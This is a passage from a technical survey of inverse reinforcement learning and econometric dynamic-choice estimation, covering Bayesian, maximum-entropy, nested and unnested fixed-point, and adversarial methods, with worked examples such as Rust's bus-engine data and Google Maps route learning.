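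1. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
2. Compute the action values of the current policy under the new reward.
3. If some action now beats the policy's choice, improve the policy until it is optimal again. This usually takes only a few steps, because neighbouring rewards have similar policies.
4. Move to the new reward if it is more probable than the old one. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

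After many steps, the sampler visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states and ε is the error.

The proof has two weaknesses. First, it requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The justification given is that multiplying the rewards afterwards does not change the best policy. But at a fixed α, smaller rewards make choices noisier, so the result does not cover large problems with a nearly consistent agent. Second, the formula for the posterior treats the softmax denominator as a constant, although it depends on the reward. For "go, stop" this would leave only exp(1.9b/σ), so an observer would learn nothing about a. Later methods keep the denominator.

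In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards and policies with clearly smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated agents were good but not perfect, the case the older algorithm handles badly.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose expected feature counts equal the agent's. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, such a policy has the same expected reward as the agent under any weights. In the ten runs above, the average feature counts are 0.1 for stopping at S and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for stopping at M. A policy with these counts earns an average of 0.1a + 0.72b per run, as the agent did.

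However, many policies may have the same feature counts. If three routes from A to B have identical features, any division of traffic among them matches the observed feature counts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the division with the highest entropy, a principle they take from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. In this example, each route gets a probability of one third. Maximizing entropy lets the observer avoid assuming any preference that the feature counts do not require. It does not imply that the agent enjoys randomness.

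In the form that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey gave it in 2010, the method solves a constrained problem:

maximise E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] = f̃.

Here f is the list of features and f̃ is the agent's average feature counts. The method maximises the *causal entropy*, which measures only the randomness of the agent's choices.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier θ to each constraint. For a fixed θ, the best policy maximises entropy plus θ times the expected feature counts. This is the problem of an agent with reward θ · f and an entropy bonus at σ = 1, so the answer is the softmax policy with soft values. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights. What remains is to choose θ to minimise

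V_θ(s₀) − θ · f̃,

where s₀ is the starting state. This function, the dual of the original problem, is convex, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a false minimum. Its slope is the expected feature counts minus the observed ones, so each step of the search is

θ ← θ + step size × (observed feature counts − expected feature counts).

Computing the expected counts takes two passes. The backward pass works back from the end of the problem, applying the soft Bellman equation to find V, Q and the probability of each action. The forward pass starts with all the probability in s₀ and spreads it through the states using the action and transition probabilities. Summing the discounted visits, each multiplied by its features, gives the expected counts.

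For the ten runs, we start from θ = (0, 0). The backward pass gives V(M) = log 2 = 0.693, and the agent goes at S with probability 0.651. The forward pass gives expected counts of 0.349 for stopping at S and 0.9 × 0.651 × 0.5 = 0.293 for stopping at M. The observed counts are 0.1 and 0.72, so the first step changes a and b in proportion to the differences, −0.249 and 0.427. Repeating the two passes leads to (−0.22, 2.08), the same reward that maximised the likelihood.

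### Why ordinary and soft values disagree about routes

Ziebart and colleagues use the three routes to argue against ordinary action values. Suppose one route leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and then split. With ordinary values, the two roads out of A are equally good, so each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and the two routes that share a road have 25% each. The probabilities may differ on the return trip, although the routes are the same. This problem, called label bias, means that the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

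Soft values remove the bias because the shared road leads to two routes, which raises its soft value by log 2 and makes the agent twice as likely to choose it as a road that leads to only one.

But that correction makes the prediction depend on how the observer counts routes. If the two routes differ only in which side of a small traffic island they pass, drivers are unlikely to find the shared road twice as attractive. Economists call this weakness of the softmax rule the red bus/blue bus problem, since painting half the buses another colour should not attract more commuters. Which set of values is more realistic depends on whether the extra routes are real alternatives.

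### The same estimator in econometrics

Rust's method starts with a value of θ, solves the soft Bellman equation, computes the likelihood of the recorded choices, and repeats with a better θ. The next section covers the computation this repeated solving requires. Rust derived the choice probabilities from Gumbel shocks, and Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formulas from maximum entropy.

The estimates agree too, as is easiest to see with known transitions, no randomness in them and no discounting. Let σ = 1. The softmax rule then gives log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), and Q(sₜ, aₜ) = θ · f(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁). When these are added up over a complete run, each V(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the next step's −V(sₜ₊₁), which leaves

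log L(θ) = θ · f̃ − V_θ(s₀).

This is the negative of the function from the constrained problem, so the θ that maximises the likelihood is the θ that matches the feature counts.

Rawat and Rust state the equivalence more generally, but discounting and random transitions weaken it slightly. With discounting, the terms cancel only if the log-probability at step t is also weighted by γᵗ. With random transitions, they cancel only on average. Suppose the two-prize agent sets out once on the half-blocked road and happens to reach M and stop there. Its count for the big prize is 0.9, but no policy has an expected count above 0.45, so the constraint has no solution. The likelihood is conditioned on the agent's arrival at M, so this luck does not affect it. With enough data from an agent that fits the model, both methods converge on the same answer.

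Maximum likelihood also works with ordinary values. Ratia and colleagues compute the slope of each action's log-probability by taking the feature counts expected after that action, subtracting their probability-weighted average over all actions, and dividing by σ. The slope is undefined at rewards where the best policy changes, but such rewards are rare. In a grid world and a sailing simulator, their likelihood method did better than the two other methods they tested. An approximation that treats the best policy as fixed while computing the slope was much faster and almost as accurate.

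### Random transitions and the taste for risk

The 2008 version of maximum entropy has a fault that appears only when transitions are random. It maximises the entropy of whole paths, so luck counts towards entropy along with choice. To make the calculation manageable, Ziebart and colleagues assume that random transitions have little effect on behaviour. Their backward pass then values an action at

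Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)),

where the soft Bellman equation, without discounting, has r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The logarithm of an average of exponentials is always at least as large as the plain average, and the best outcomes dominate it.

Suppose that an agent chooses between a certain prize of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. The soft Bellman equation values both options at 1 and predicts that the agent will gamble half the time. The 2008 formula values the gamble at log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 and predicts that the agent will gamble 61% of the time. With prizes of 5 and 10, its prediction rises to 99%. The mistake also affects the recovered reward. If the agent gambled half the time and the certain prize was known to be worth 1, an observer using the 2008 formula would infer that the larger prize was worth 1.49 instead of 2.

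Causal entropy corrects this by excluding the randomness of the transitions. The fault did not affect the original application, a model of taxi drivers' routes around Pittsburgh, because the road network in the model was deterministic.

### What a posterior adds

A maximum likelihood estimate is a single reward, even if many others fit equally well. Standard errors show how much it might change with new data, but they don't include uncertainty about the assumption used to choose it over its shaped versions. A posterior includes the alternatives, but if two rewards give the same choice probabilities, no amount of data changes their relative probability, so the prior alone determines how the posterior divides probability between them.

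Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made computing a posterior over rewards faster by sampling action values and calculating the reward from them, which avoids solving the model at every step. In a grid with 144 states, their sampler, ValueWalk, took 0.77 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. The two methods' samples matched in a smaller grid. In simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours, while an approximate method called AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) took 1 to 5 minutes.

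AVRIL is a variational method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior, which takes much less computation than sampling. But it keeps only one estimate of the action values, so it understates the uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next, and uses PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

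In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) keep the speed of the variational approach but model the uncertainty in the action values, including how they vary together. They describe the computational effort of their method, QVIRL, as comparable to AVRIL's. They tested the methods on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each. In the table, returns are scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the best possible return is 100.

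| Method | States whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | Return of a policy planned from the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

QVIRL comes close to the much slower sampler, while AVRIL's 90% intervals miss the true reward almost half the time. The test was favourable because the simulated agents followed exactly the softmax rule that the methods assumed, with the same σ, and the prior was close to the distribution that generated the rewards.

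A real agent's σ is unknown. Without a prior or a limit on the rewards, a wrong σ only rescales the estimates. In a Bayesian method, the prior has a fixed scale, so a wrong σ can also change the predictions. Bajgar and colleagues tested this by running QVIRL on records from agents at four noise levels, using each of the four as the assumed level in turn. With little data, overestimating the noise gave more accurate predictions of the best action. With more data, the correct level mattered more, but overestimating the noise slightly was still safer than underestimating it. They suggest inferring the noise level along with the reward. The prior would then have to determine how much of an agent's consistency comes from large rewards and how much from low noise, because the agent's choices don't distinguish the two.

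## Estimating the reward without repeatedly solving the model

Searching for the most likely reward requires solving the forward problem again for every trial value of θ. Solving it by repeated sweeps through the Bellman recursion is slow if the agent is patient. At γ = 0.9999, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes up to 46,000 sweeps.

*Policy iteration* is usually faster. It starts with any policy, finds that policy's value by solving |S| linear equations, switches to the softmax policy for those values, and repeats until nothing changes. A few steps are usually enough, but according to Rawat and Rust each step takes about |S|³ operations, so ten times as many states means a thousand times as much work per step.

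If there are 1,000 states and the search tries 200 values of θ, with 5 steps of policy iteration for each, the observer has to solve 1,000 linear systems, each taking about a billion operations. A method that economists developed in the 1990s requires solving only 6 systems if the reward has five features. This method and its alternatives assume that the observer can list every state and either knows the transitions or has estimated them beforehand.

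### Harold Zurcher's buses as a test case

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes bus-engine replacement as the standard benchmark for these methods in economics. Rust divided the mileage since the last replacement into 90 states of 5,000 miles each. Each month, a bus stays in its state with probability 0.35, moves up one state with probability 0.64, and moves up two with probability 0.01. Keeping the engine in state x costs 0.001θ₁x, and replacing it costs RC. Rust fixed σ at 1 and γ at 0.9999, which left θ₁ and RC as the unknown reward parameters.

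From 8,156 monthly observations, Rust estimated RC at 9.76 and θ₁ at 2.63, with standard errors of 1.23 and 0.62. Replacing an engine cost $8,062 on average, so one unit of reward is worth about $826. An engine with 200,000 miles therefore costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one.

Rust also fitted the model with γ = 0, which assumes a manager with no foresight. The estimates become 7.31 and 70.3, which imply that the same engine costs about $3,100 a month more to run than a new one. The far-sighted version fits better, and a difference in fit this large would arise less than once in 2,000 times if Zurcher had no foresight. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) resolved some discrepancies in how the data had been processed and got essentially the same result.

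However, the test depends on the assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust let them be a cubic function of mileage, the two versions fitted equally well. This is expected because, for any softmax policy, there is a reward that explains it without foresight.

### Nested fixed point

Rust's estimation method puts one loop inside another:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the mileage records alone.
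2. Choose a trial θ.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that θ by policy iteration. The solution is a *fixed point*, a set of values that the recursion returns unchanged.
4. Compute the likelihood of the recorded choices and its slope, use them to choose a better θ, and go back to step 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The slope depends on how the value of each state changes with each parameter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these changes are the feature counts expected from that state under the current policy. They are the solutions of linear systems with the same matrix as the last step of policy iteration, so a program that has already factorised that matrix can compute them with little extra work.

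On Rust's IBM PC, step 3 took two steps of policy iteration and about 60 seconds. Computing the likelihood and its slope over 16,000 bus-months took another 180 seconds, so the inner loop took only a quarter of the time. With 900 states, the same routine would have taken nearly 17 hours for each trial θ. Rust could more than halve the time by exploiting the many zeros in the transition matrix, since a bus never moves up more than two states in a month, but not every problem has so many zeros. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the method as statistically right but hard to carry out.

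### Gradients through the Bellman recursion

*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) presents a method that updates θ after every observed action and then discards the observation. This suits an observer who watches someone for months and wants a current estimate throughout.

Their agent follows a softmax rule with ordinary action values, which contain a maximum. A maximum has no well-defined slope where two actions tie, so they replace it with

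(1/k) log Σ exp(k Q(s, a)),

which approaches the maximum as k grows. When the two-prize agent's values at S are 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives 1.413 at k = 1 and 0.902 at k = 10. With k = 1/σ, it is the soft Bellman equation.

Differentiating the smoothed recursion with respect to θ gives a second recursion, for the slopes of V and Q. The slope of V(s) is an average of the slopes of Q(s, a) over actions, with more weight on better actions. The slope of Q(s, a) is the slope of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected slope of V in the next state. Running both recursions gives the slope of the latest action's log-probability, which is then used to adjust θ by a small step that increases this log-probability.

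The method works for both linear and nonlinear rewards. But it saves storage more than computation, because both recursions must run again after each change in θ, with a separate slope for every parameter in every state. Li and Burdick prove convergence only to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, so they start from several random values of θ.

### Making the Bellman equation a constraint

Su and Judd (2012) use a constrained optimizer to choose θ and the action values Q together, maximising the likelihood subject to the soft Bellman equation. The equation has to hold only at the final answer, so the optimizer doesn't have to solve the model exactly for poor values of θ. The drawback is that the problem is larger, with at least one extra unknown and one extra constraint for every state.

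Su and Judd reported that their method was much faster than nested fixed point. Iskhakov and colleagues (2016) replied that the comparison had set γ close to 1 and run nested fixed point with repeated sweeps of the recursion, which are slow at such values. According to Rawat and Rust's summary of the reply, the two methods take about equally long when nested fixed point uses policy iteration, and nested fixed point is faster with large samples. Rust had a stake in the result, since he invented nested fixed point and co-wrote the reply, but his 1987 program already used the faster solver.

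A later test by Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, was also unfavourable to constrained optimization. They simulated a grocery store with 540 states and an irregular cost of holding stock. They ran the constrained method from 600 combinations of starting point and cost model. It finished much sooner than nested fixed point, but its best estimate explained only 58% of the variation in the true cost, compared with 98% for nested fixed point.

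### Computing values from the observed policy

Hotz and Miller (1993) removed the inner loop by using the fact that the agent has already solved the forward problem. Its record shows its policy, at least approximately, and the value of a known policy is linear in the rewards. Their *conditional choice probability* method has three steps:

1. Estimate the policy π̂ from the data, for example by the share of visits to each state on which the agent took each action.
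2. For each feature, solve one linear system to find the feature counts expected from every state under π̂. Solve one more for the expected noise bonus, the discounted sum of σ times the entropy of π̂.
3. Write each action value as Q(s, a) = θ · F(s, a) + E(s, a), where F holds the feature counts after taking a and E is the later noise bonus. Both are now known numbers, so an ordinary logit regression can estimate θ.

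With five features, step 2 requires solving six linear systems, however many values of θ the regression evaluates. The systems share one matrix, so if it is factorised once, solving all six takes little more computation than solving one. The log-likelihood in step 3 is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

The ten runs of the two-prize agent show how this works, with σ = 1. The agent stopped at M on 8 of 9 visits, and the entropy of those choices is 0.349. M is therefore worth 0.889b + 0.349, and going to M from S is worth 0.8b + 0.314. The odds of stopping at M were 8 to 1, so b = log 8 ≈ 2.08. The odds of going to M from S were 9 to 1, so 0.8b + 0.314 − a = log 9, which gives a ≈ −0.22. These estimates match the earlier maximum likelihood estimates exactly because two parameters can reproduce both observed frequencies. With fewer parameters than frequencies, the two methods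 usually give somewhat different estimates.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that both methods maximise the same kind of likelihood but use different policies to value future rewards. Nested fixed point uses the policy optimal for the trial θ, while Hotz and Miller's method uses the estimated policy π̂.

The bus problem allows a further shortcut because replacing an engine resets its mileage. If Zurcher replaces an engine next month, its mileage today makes no difference afterwards. The value of a state x is then −RC − σ log π(replace | x) plus a constant that is the same for all x. An observer can use these values to calculate the difference between keeping and replacing without solving a linear system. Oğuz and Bray note that methods of this type depend on special structure, which is rare in problems with several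 state variables.

### The price of a poor policy estimate

Zurcher replaced 60 engines in those 8,156 bus-months, fewer than one for each of the 90 states. He replaced none in the 24 lowest states, and no bus reached the 12 highest. The estimated probability of replacement is therefore zero in some states and undefined in others, although under the softmax rule the true probability is positive in every state. The shortcut for the buses uses the logarithm of the estimated probability, which is undefined where the estimate is zero.

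A poor estimate in one state also distorts what the observer infers from choices in others. Suppose the two-prize agent has true rewards (a, b) = (0.5, 1) and soft values at σ = 1. The observer knows that b = 1 and has watched the agent at S many times, but most records end there. The observer has seen only three visits to M, and the agent stopped on all three, which has a 39% chance of happening. The estimated policy therefore always stops at M, so M appears to be worth 1 instead of 1.313. To explain how often the agent goes at S, the observer estimates a as 0.22 instead of 0.5, and more visits to S would not correct this error.

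The usual remedy is to smooth the policy estimate using data from similar states. In their simulated store, Oğuz and Bray averaged the choice frequencies over neighbouring stock levels and relied more on these averages in states with fewer observations. Smoothing fills in the zeros, but it introduces errors where behaviour changes sharply between similar states.

### Nested pseudo-likelihood

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) use the estimated reward to improve the policy estimate. After running the Hotz–Miller steps once, the observer computes the softmax policy implied by the new θ, uses it as π̂, and runs steps 2 and 3 again. In the example above, b = 1 implies that the agent stops at M with probability 0.731, so in the second round the observer computes a value of 1.313 for M and recovers a = 0.5. One correction is enough here because nothing comes after M, but longer problems may take several.

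This swaps the inner and outer loops of the nested fixed point algorithm. Each round estimates θ in full and then takes one step of policy iteration. With five features, ten rounds require solving 60 linear systems instead of 1,000.

Small errors in π̂ also have little effect on the method, because a small change to the best policy hardly changes its value. At M, the best probability of stopping is 0.731, which gives a value of 1.313 including the noise bonus. A probability of 0.8 gives 1.300, and 0.9 gives 1.225, so an error about two and a half times as large lowers the value by nearly seven times as much. With enough data, the error in π̂ no longer affects the precision of θ.

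Rawat and Rust consider the Hotz–Miller method less efficient than nested fixed point because of the noise in π̂. But Sanghvi and colleagues note that the method is the same as the first round of nested pseudo-likelihood. If its last step is maximum likelihood, its disadvantage should therefore also disappear in large samples. In small samples, an observer can run more rounds or use the version by Chernozhukov and colleagues (2022), which corrects for first-stage error directly.

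If the rounds converge, they reach the same estimate as the nested fixed point method. They are guaranteed to converge only if the initial π̂ is close enough to the true policy, so this method may also fail where data are scarcest.

### A closed form for unrestricted rewards

Kalweit and colleagues (2020) give every action in every state its own reward and calculate all of them without searching over θ. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, restate the method, which is called inverse action-value iteration. It assumes a softmax agent with ordinary action values. For σ = 1, the choice rule implies

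r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + c(s),

where c(s) is the same for every action in s. If the observer works backwards from the end of an episode, the later Q values are already known. Each state then gives a small linear system with one equation per action, which the method solves by least squares.

These equations determine only the differences between rewards in the same state. The smallest least-squares solution makes the rewards in each state add up to zero, which is an extra assumption about the agent. For the two-prize agent with σ = 1, the method gives rewards of 0.5 for stopping at M and −0.5 for going on, and 0.025 for stopping at S and −0.025 for going. These rewards fit the choice probabilities exactly. But on the half-blocked road, they give going a value of 0.2 and stopping a value of 0.025, so the method predicts that the agent is more likely to go.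 The true values are 0.45 and 0.5, so the agent is slightly more likely to stop.

Zhu and colleagues report that the closed form is up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum entropy methods. In their simulated 5 × 5 grid, it also predicted new behaviour better than maximum causal entropy did. It therefore seems useful for describing behaviour in an unchanged environment. But it needs good data on every action, because it requires the logarithm of zero for any action the agent never took. Because it estimates a separate reward for each action in each state, it also cannot use Zurcher's decisions at 200,000 miles to learn about costs at 100,000.

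### Unnested estimators for nonlinear rewards

The Hotz–Miller method loses much of its advantage if the reward is not a weighted sum of known features, for example when running costs rise with an unknown power of mileage. The observer can no longer compute the feature counts once and reuse them. Each trial θ gives new rewards, and the observer must solve another linear system to find their value under π̂.

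Oğuz and Bray avoid this with an identity from linear programming. Let U(θ) be the list of one-step rewards expected in each state under π̂, including the noise bonus, and let V be the resulting values. For any list of weights w,

w · V = λ · U(θ),

where λ holds the discounted visits to each state under π̂ if the starting states have weights w. Finding λ takes one linear system, and λ does not depend on θ. In the ten runs, the agent went at S 90% of the time, so starting there gives λ = (1, 0.81). The value of S is therefore the one-step reward at S plus 0.81 times that at M, whatever the rewards are.

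To use this identity, they need conditions that are linear in V, which the likelihood is not. For each action a and a reference action J, the softmax rule gives

σ log[π̂(a | s)/π̂(J | s)] = r(s, a; θ) − r(s, J; θ) + γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, J)] V(s′).

Their *unnested fixed point* method adds up these equations with random weights to form a short list of combined equations, at least one more than the number of parameters. It solves one linear system for each combined equation, then searches for the θ that minimizes the squared mismatches. The search doesn't require solving any more linear systems, so the observer can repeat it from many starting points with little computation. A second round replaces the random weights with better ones that put less emphasis on poorly measured states. Oğuz and Bray prove that this version is as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, if the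 transitions are given.

They tested the methods on about a million simulated observations of the grocery store, using small neural networks with around 90 parameters to represent the cost of holding stock. With 540 states, the median time from one starting point was 6 hours for the nested methods, including Hotz–Miller, and about half a minute for the unnested one. With 5,400 states, the nested methods took 115 hours and the unnested one took 15 minutes. The unnested method was slightly less accurate in the smaller problem. Its best estimate explained 97% of the variation in the true cost, compared with 98% to 99% for the nested methods.

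Oğuz and Bray then applied the method to laundry detergent in 67 shops of a Shanghai retailer, using a model with 54,000 states. Solving the linear systems took about three and a half hours, and each search took 1.4 minutes on average. Of 1,000 searches, 383 ended within 0.5% of the best fit, so they reported all 383 cost functions instead of choosing one.

They acknowledge that their method improves on Hotz and Miller's only when the reward is nonlinear. The bus problem has a linear reward, and the methods give almost the same answers there. econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), a benchmark from a software package, compares them on simulated buses with 20 mileage states, γ = 0.95 and 40,000 observations per trial.

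| Method | Running cost per state (true value 0.01) | Replacement cost (true value 2) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 0.012 | 2.011 | 4.2 |
| Constrained optimization | 0.012 | 2.011 | 0.8 |
| Conditional choice probabilities | 0.011 | 2.008 | 3.2 |
| Unnested fixed point | 0.011 | 2.009 | 0.2 |

A modern computer solves 20 linear equations in well under a millisecond, so these times mostly reflect how the programs were written. The simulated manager also replaces at least 12% of engines every month, which gives nearly 5,000 replacements per trial, while Rust had 60. This makes the first-stage policy estimate accurate almost everywhere, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a record with as few replacements as Zurcher's.

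## Large problems and unknown transitions

Rust described an engine by its mileage alone and needed only 90 states. With five such variables, an equally fine grid would have 90⁵ (about 5.9 billion) states, and one step of policy iteration would take on the order of 10²⁹ operations.

Rawat and Rust describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the table of values with a function, such as a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The observer tunes these numbers until the Bellman equation nearly holds at a sample of states. But the remaining mismatch can be a poor guide to the error in the values. If the function is too high by C everywhere, the mismatch is only (1 − γ)C, so at Rust's γ of 0.9999 an error of 100 produces a mismatch of 0.01. A uniform error like this does not change any choice, but errors in the differences between states' values can.

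The observer may also have to learn the transitions from the record. The Bellman equation averages over possible next states, but the record contains only the one that occurred. Suppose the two-prize agent takes the road that is blocked half the time, a choice worth 0.45. The discounted value of the next state is either 0.9 or 0, so even the correct Q is off by 0.45 every time. The squared error is then about 0.2 instead of zero, and an observer who minimises it will distort the values to make the next state seem more predictable.

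### A road map with 200 million states

On a road map, the transitions are known because a given turn always leads to the same road, and the only difficulty is size. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred drivers' route preferences across all of Google Maps. The states are 200 million road segments and the actions are turns. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from other dates. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 segments.

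Learning a reward was more practical than learning a policy because a policy needs a separate set of turns for every destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of road segments. The reward for driving along a segment is the same whatever the destination, so Google can compute it once, store it, and answer each request for a route with ordinary shortest-path software.

They started from maximum entropy estimation and reduced its computation in several ways. They divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. They also merged any segment with only one exit into the next one and split up junctions with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times faster without making the routes less accurate. The backward pass normally starts with a value at the destination alone, and each sweep carries information one segment further. They instead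 started with the value of the best route from every segment, which a standard algorithm finds quickly, and this made training 16% faster.

Their main algorithm, RHIP, applies the soft Bellman equation for only H steps and assumes that the driver follows the best route after that. With H = 1 it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum entropy. RHIP gave the most accurate routes with H = 10, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

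The limit on H also fixes a problem with soft values on road maps. Soft values count every possible route, including ones that loop. If every segment has three exits, each with reward r, there are 3ⁿ routes of n segments, each with weight exp(rn). The total weight over all route lengths is infinite if r is above −log 3, or about −1.1. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and they saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

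The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual connections in the road network, and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. A prediction counted as correct only if the model's best route matched the driven one exactly. The baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in only nine metropolitan areas, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24%. These two relative gains are the range in the paper's "16-24% improvement in route quality". The average overlap between predicted and driven car routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

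Most of the gain came from the richer reward, not the new algorithm. In the nine areas, RHIP matched 45.5% of car routes with a linear reward and 50.3% with the largest reward model. Maximum entropy matched 50.1% with the same model.

Some of the extra parameters describe the map more than the drivers. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large positive reward for taking that road. This reward helps a route planner, but it doesn't reflect what drivers like, and it would become an error once someone corrected the map. Google also collected the trips from people using its navigation, so many drivers were presumably following its suggestions.

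### Alternating between reward and policy

If the observer does not know the transitions but can act in the environment or a simulator, it can use trial runs instead of planning, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) did in guided cost learning. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the log-likelihood is θ · f̃ − V_θ(s₀), where V_θ(s₀) is the logarithm of the sum, over all possible trajectories, of the exponential of each trajectory's total reward. The observer can estimate this sum by sampling trajectories, dividing each one's exponential by the probability of drawing that trajectory, and averaging the results.

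The estimate is poor if the sampler misses the trajectories that contribute most to it. For example, if one trajectory in a million has a total reward of 20 and the rest have zero, that trajectory contributes e²⁰, or about 485 million, while the others together contribute about one million. A random sampler will almost never find it. Guided cost learning therefore trains the sampler to find trajectories that score highly under the current reward function, uses them to improve that function, and repeats.

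Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016), uses a classifier called a discriminator, which learns to tell the agent's states and actions from those of a learner. The learner is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the agent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe this whole family of methods as a game in which one player chooses a reward f and the other a policy π:

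minimise over π the maximum over f of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

J is the expected total reward and π_E is the agent's policy. The game suits imitation better than reward recovery because, once the learner behaves exactly like the agent, the difference between their expected total rewards is zero for every reward function f. The final f therefore need not resemble the agent's reward.

Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, by building a reward into the discriminator:

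D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)], where f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the agent, g is meant to be the reward, and h to absorb any shaping. In each round, the method collects runs from the learner, adjusts g and h to improve D, and trains the learner on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.

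When the learner visits the same states as the agent, the best discriminator has exp f equal to the agent's own choice probability, so f = log π_E(a | s). For a softmax agent with σ = 1 in a deterministic world, this equals r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s), so one solution sets g to the true reward r and h to the true value function V. In the two-prize example, the agent goes at S with probability 0.664, so f = log 0.664 ≈ −0.41. The true reward and value function give the same result, 0 + 0.9 × 1.313 − 1.591 ≈ −0.41. But g = −0.41 with h = 0 fits equally well, and this is the trivial reward again. AIRL can exclude it only by requiring g to depend on the state alone.

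Random transitions cause another problem. On the half-blocked road, the agent goes with probability 0.523, so f must be −0.65 whether or not it gets through. The true reward and values give −0.06 if it reaches M and −1.24 if it doesn't, so they match f only on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes state-only rewards and deterministic transitions as strong conditions that AIRL needs to recover a reward. The states must also be linked in the way that the chessboard's squares were not.

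### Restarting the learner where the agent went

In each round of these methods, the learner has to find a good policy for the latest reward by trial and error. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where this search is very slow. The agent walks through a branching tree and always turns left. The current reward may include a spurious prize at the end of another branch, which the learner has to find before the next round can remove it. With 30 turns, the tree has about a billion endpoints. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with |A| actions and T steps, the number of interactions grows as |A|ᵀ in the worst case.

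They avoid this search by starting the learner in states from the agent's record. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step. It places the learner in states the agent visited at that step and finds a good final action. It then moves back one step and finds a good action there, keeping the policy it has already found for the final step. Each of the T stages needs a number of interactions proportional to T³|A|²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the error allowed at that stage. That number can still be large, but it is no longer exponential.

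However, the learner has practised only on the agent's path, so one early mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar. Its total loss can reach εT², whereas that of the slower methods grows only in proportion to T. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose FILTER, which starts some runs on the agent's path and others at the usual starting point. In simulated walking and maze tasks, FILTER learned faster than a strong version of GAIL in four of five environments. FILTER needs a simulator because it must be able to start runs in any state, which a physical robot cannot do.

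*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead adds the agent's transitions to the learner's stored experience, so the learner can learn about valuable states without having to reach them. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of this idea on four simulated control tasks, in which the learner reached 90% of the agent's performance after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps.

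All these tests measured the learner's performance, not the accuracy of the recovered reward. If the learner never explores some distant states, the recovered reward can remain wrongly high there. This does no harm to a learner that keeps to the states the agent visits, but someone who uses the reward to plan in a changed environment may get a plan that leads to those distant states.

### Estimating values from the record alone

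Many observers cannot run trials, but they may not need to. Hotz and Miller's method estimates the value of the agent's own policy, so it does not need to search for a better one. Arora and Doshi describe similar early machine-learning methods, which treat the actions as labels for a classifier to predict. One, CSI, uses regression to make up for unknown transitions.

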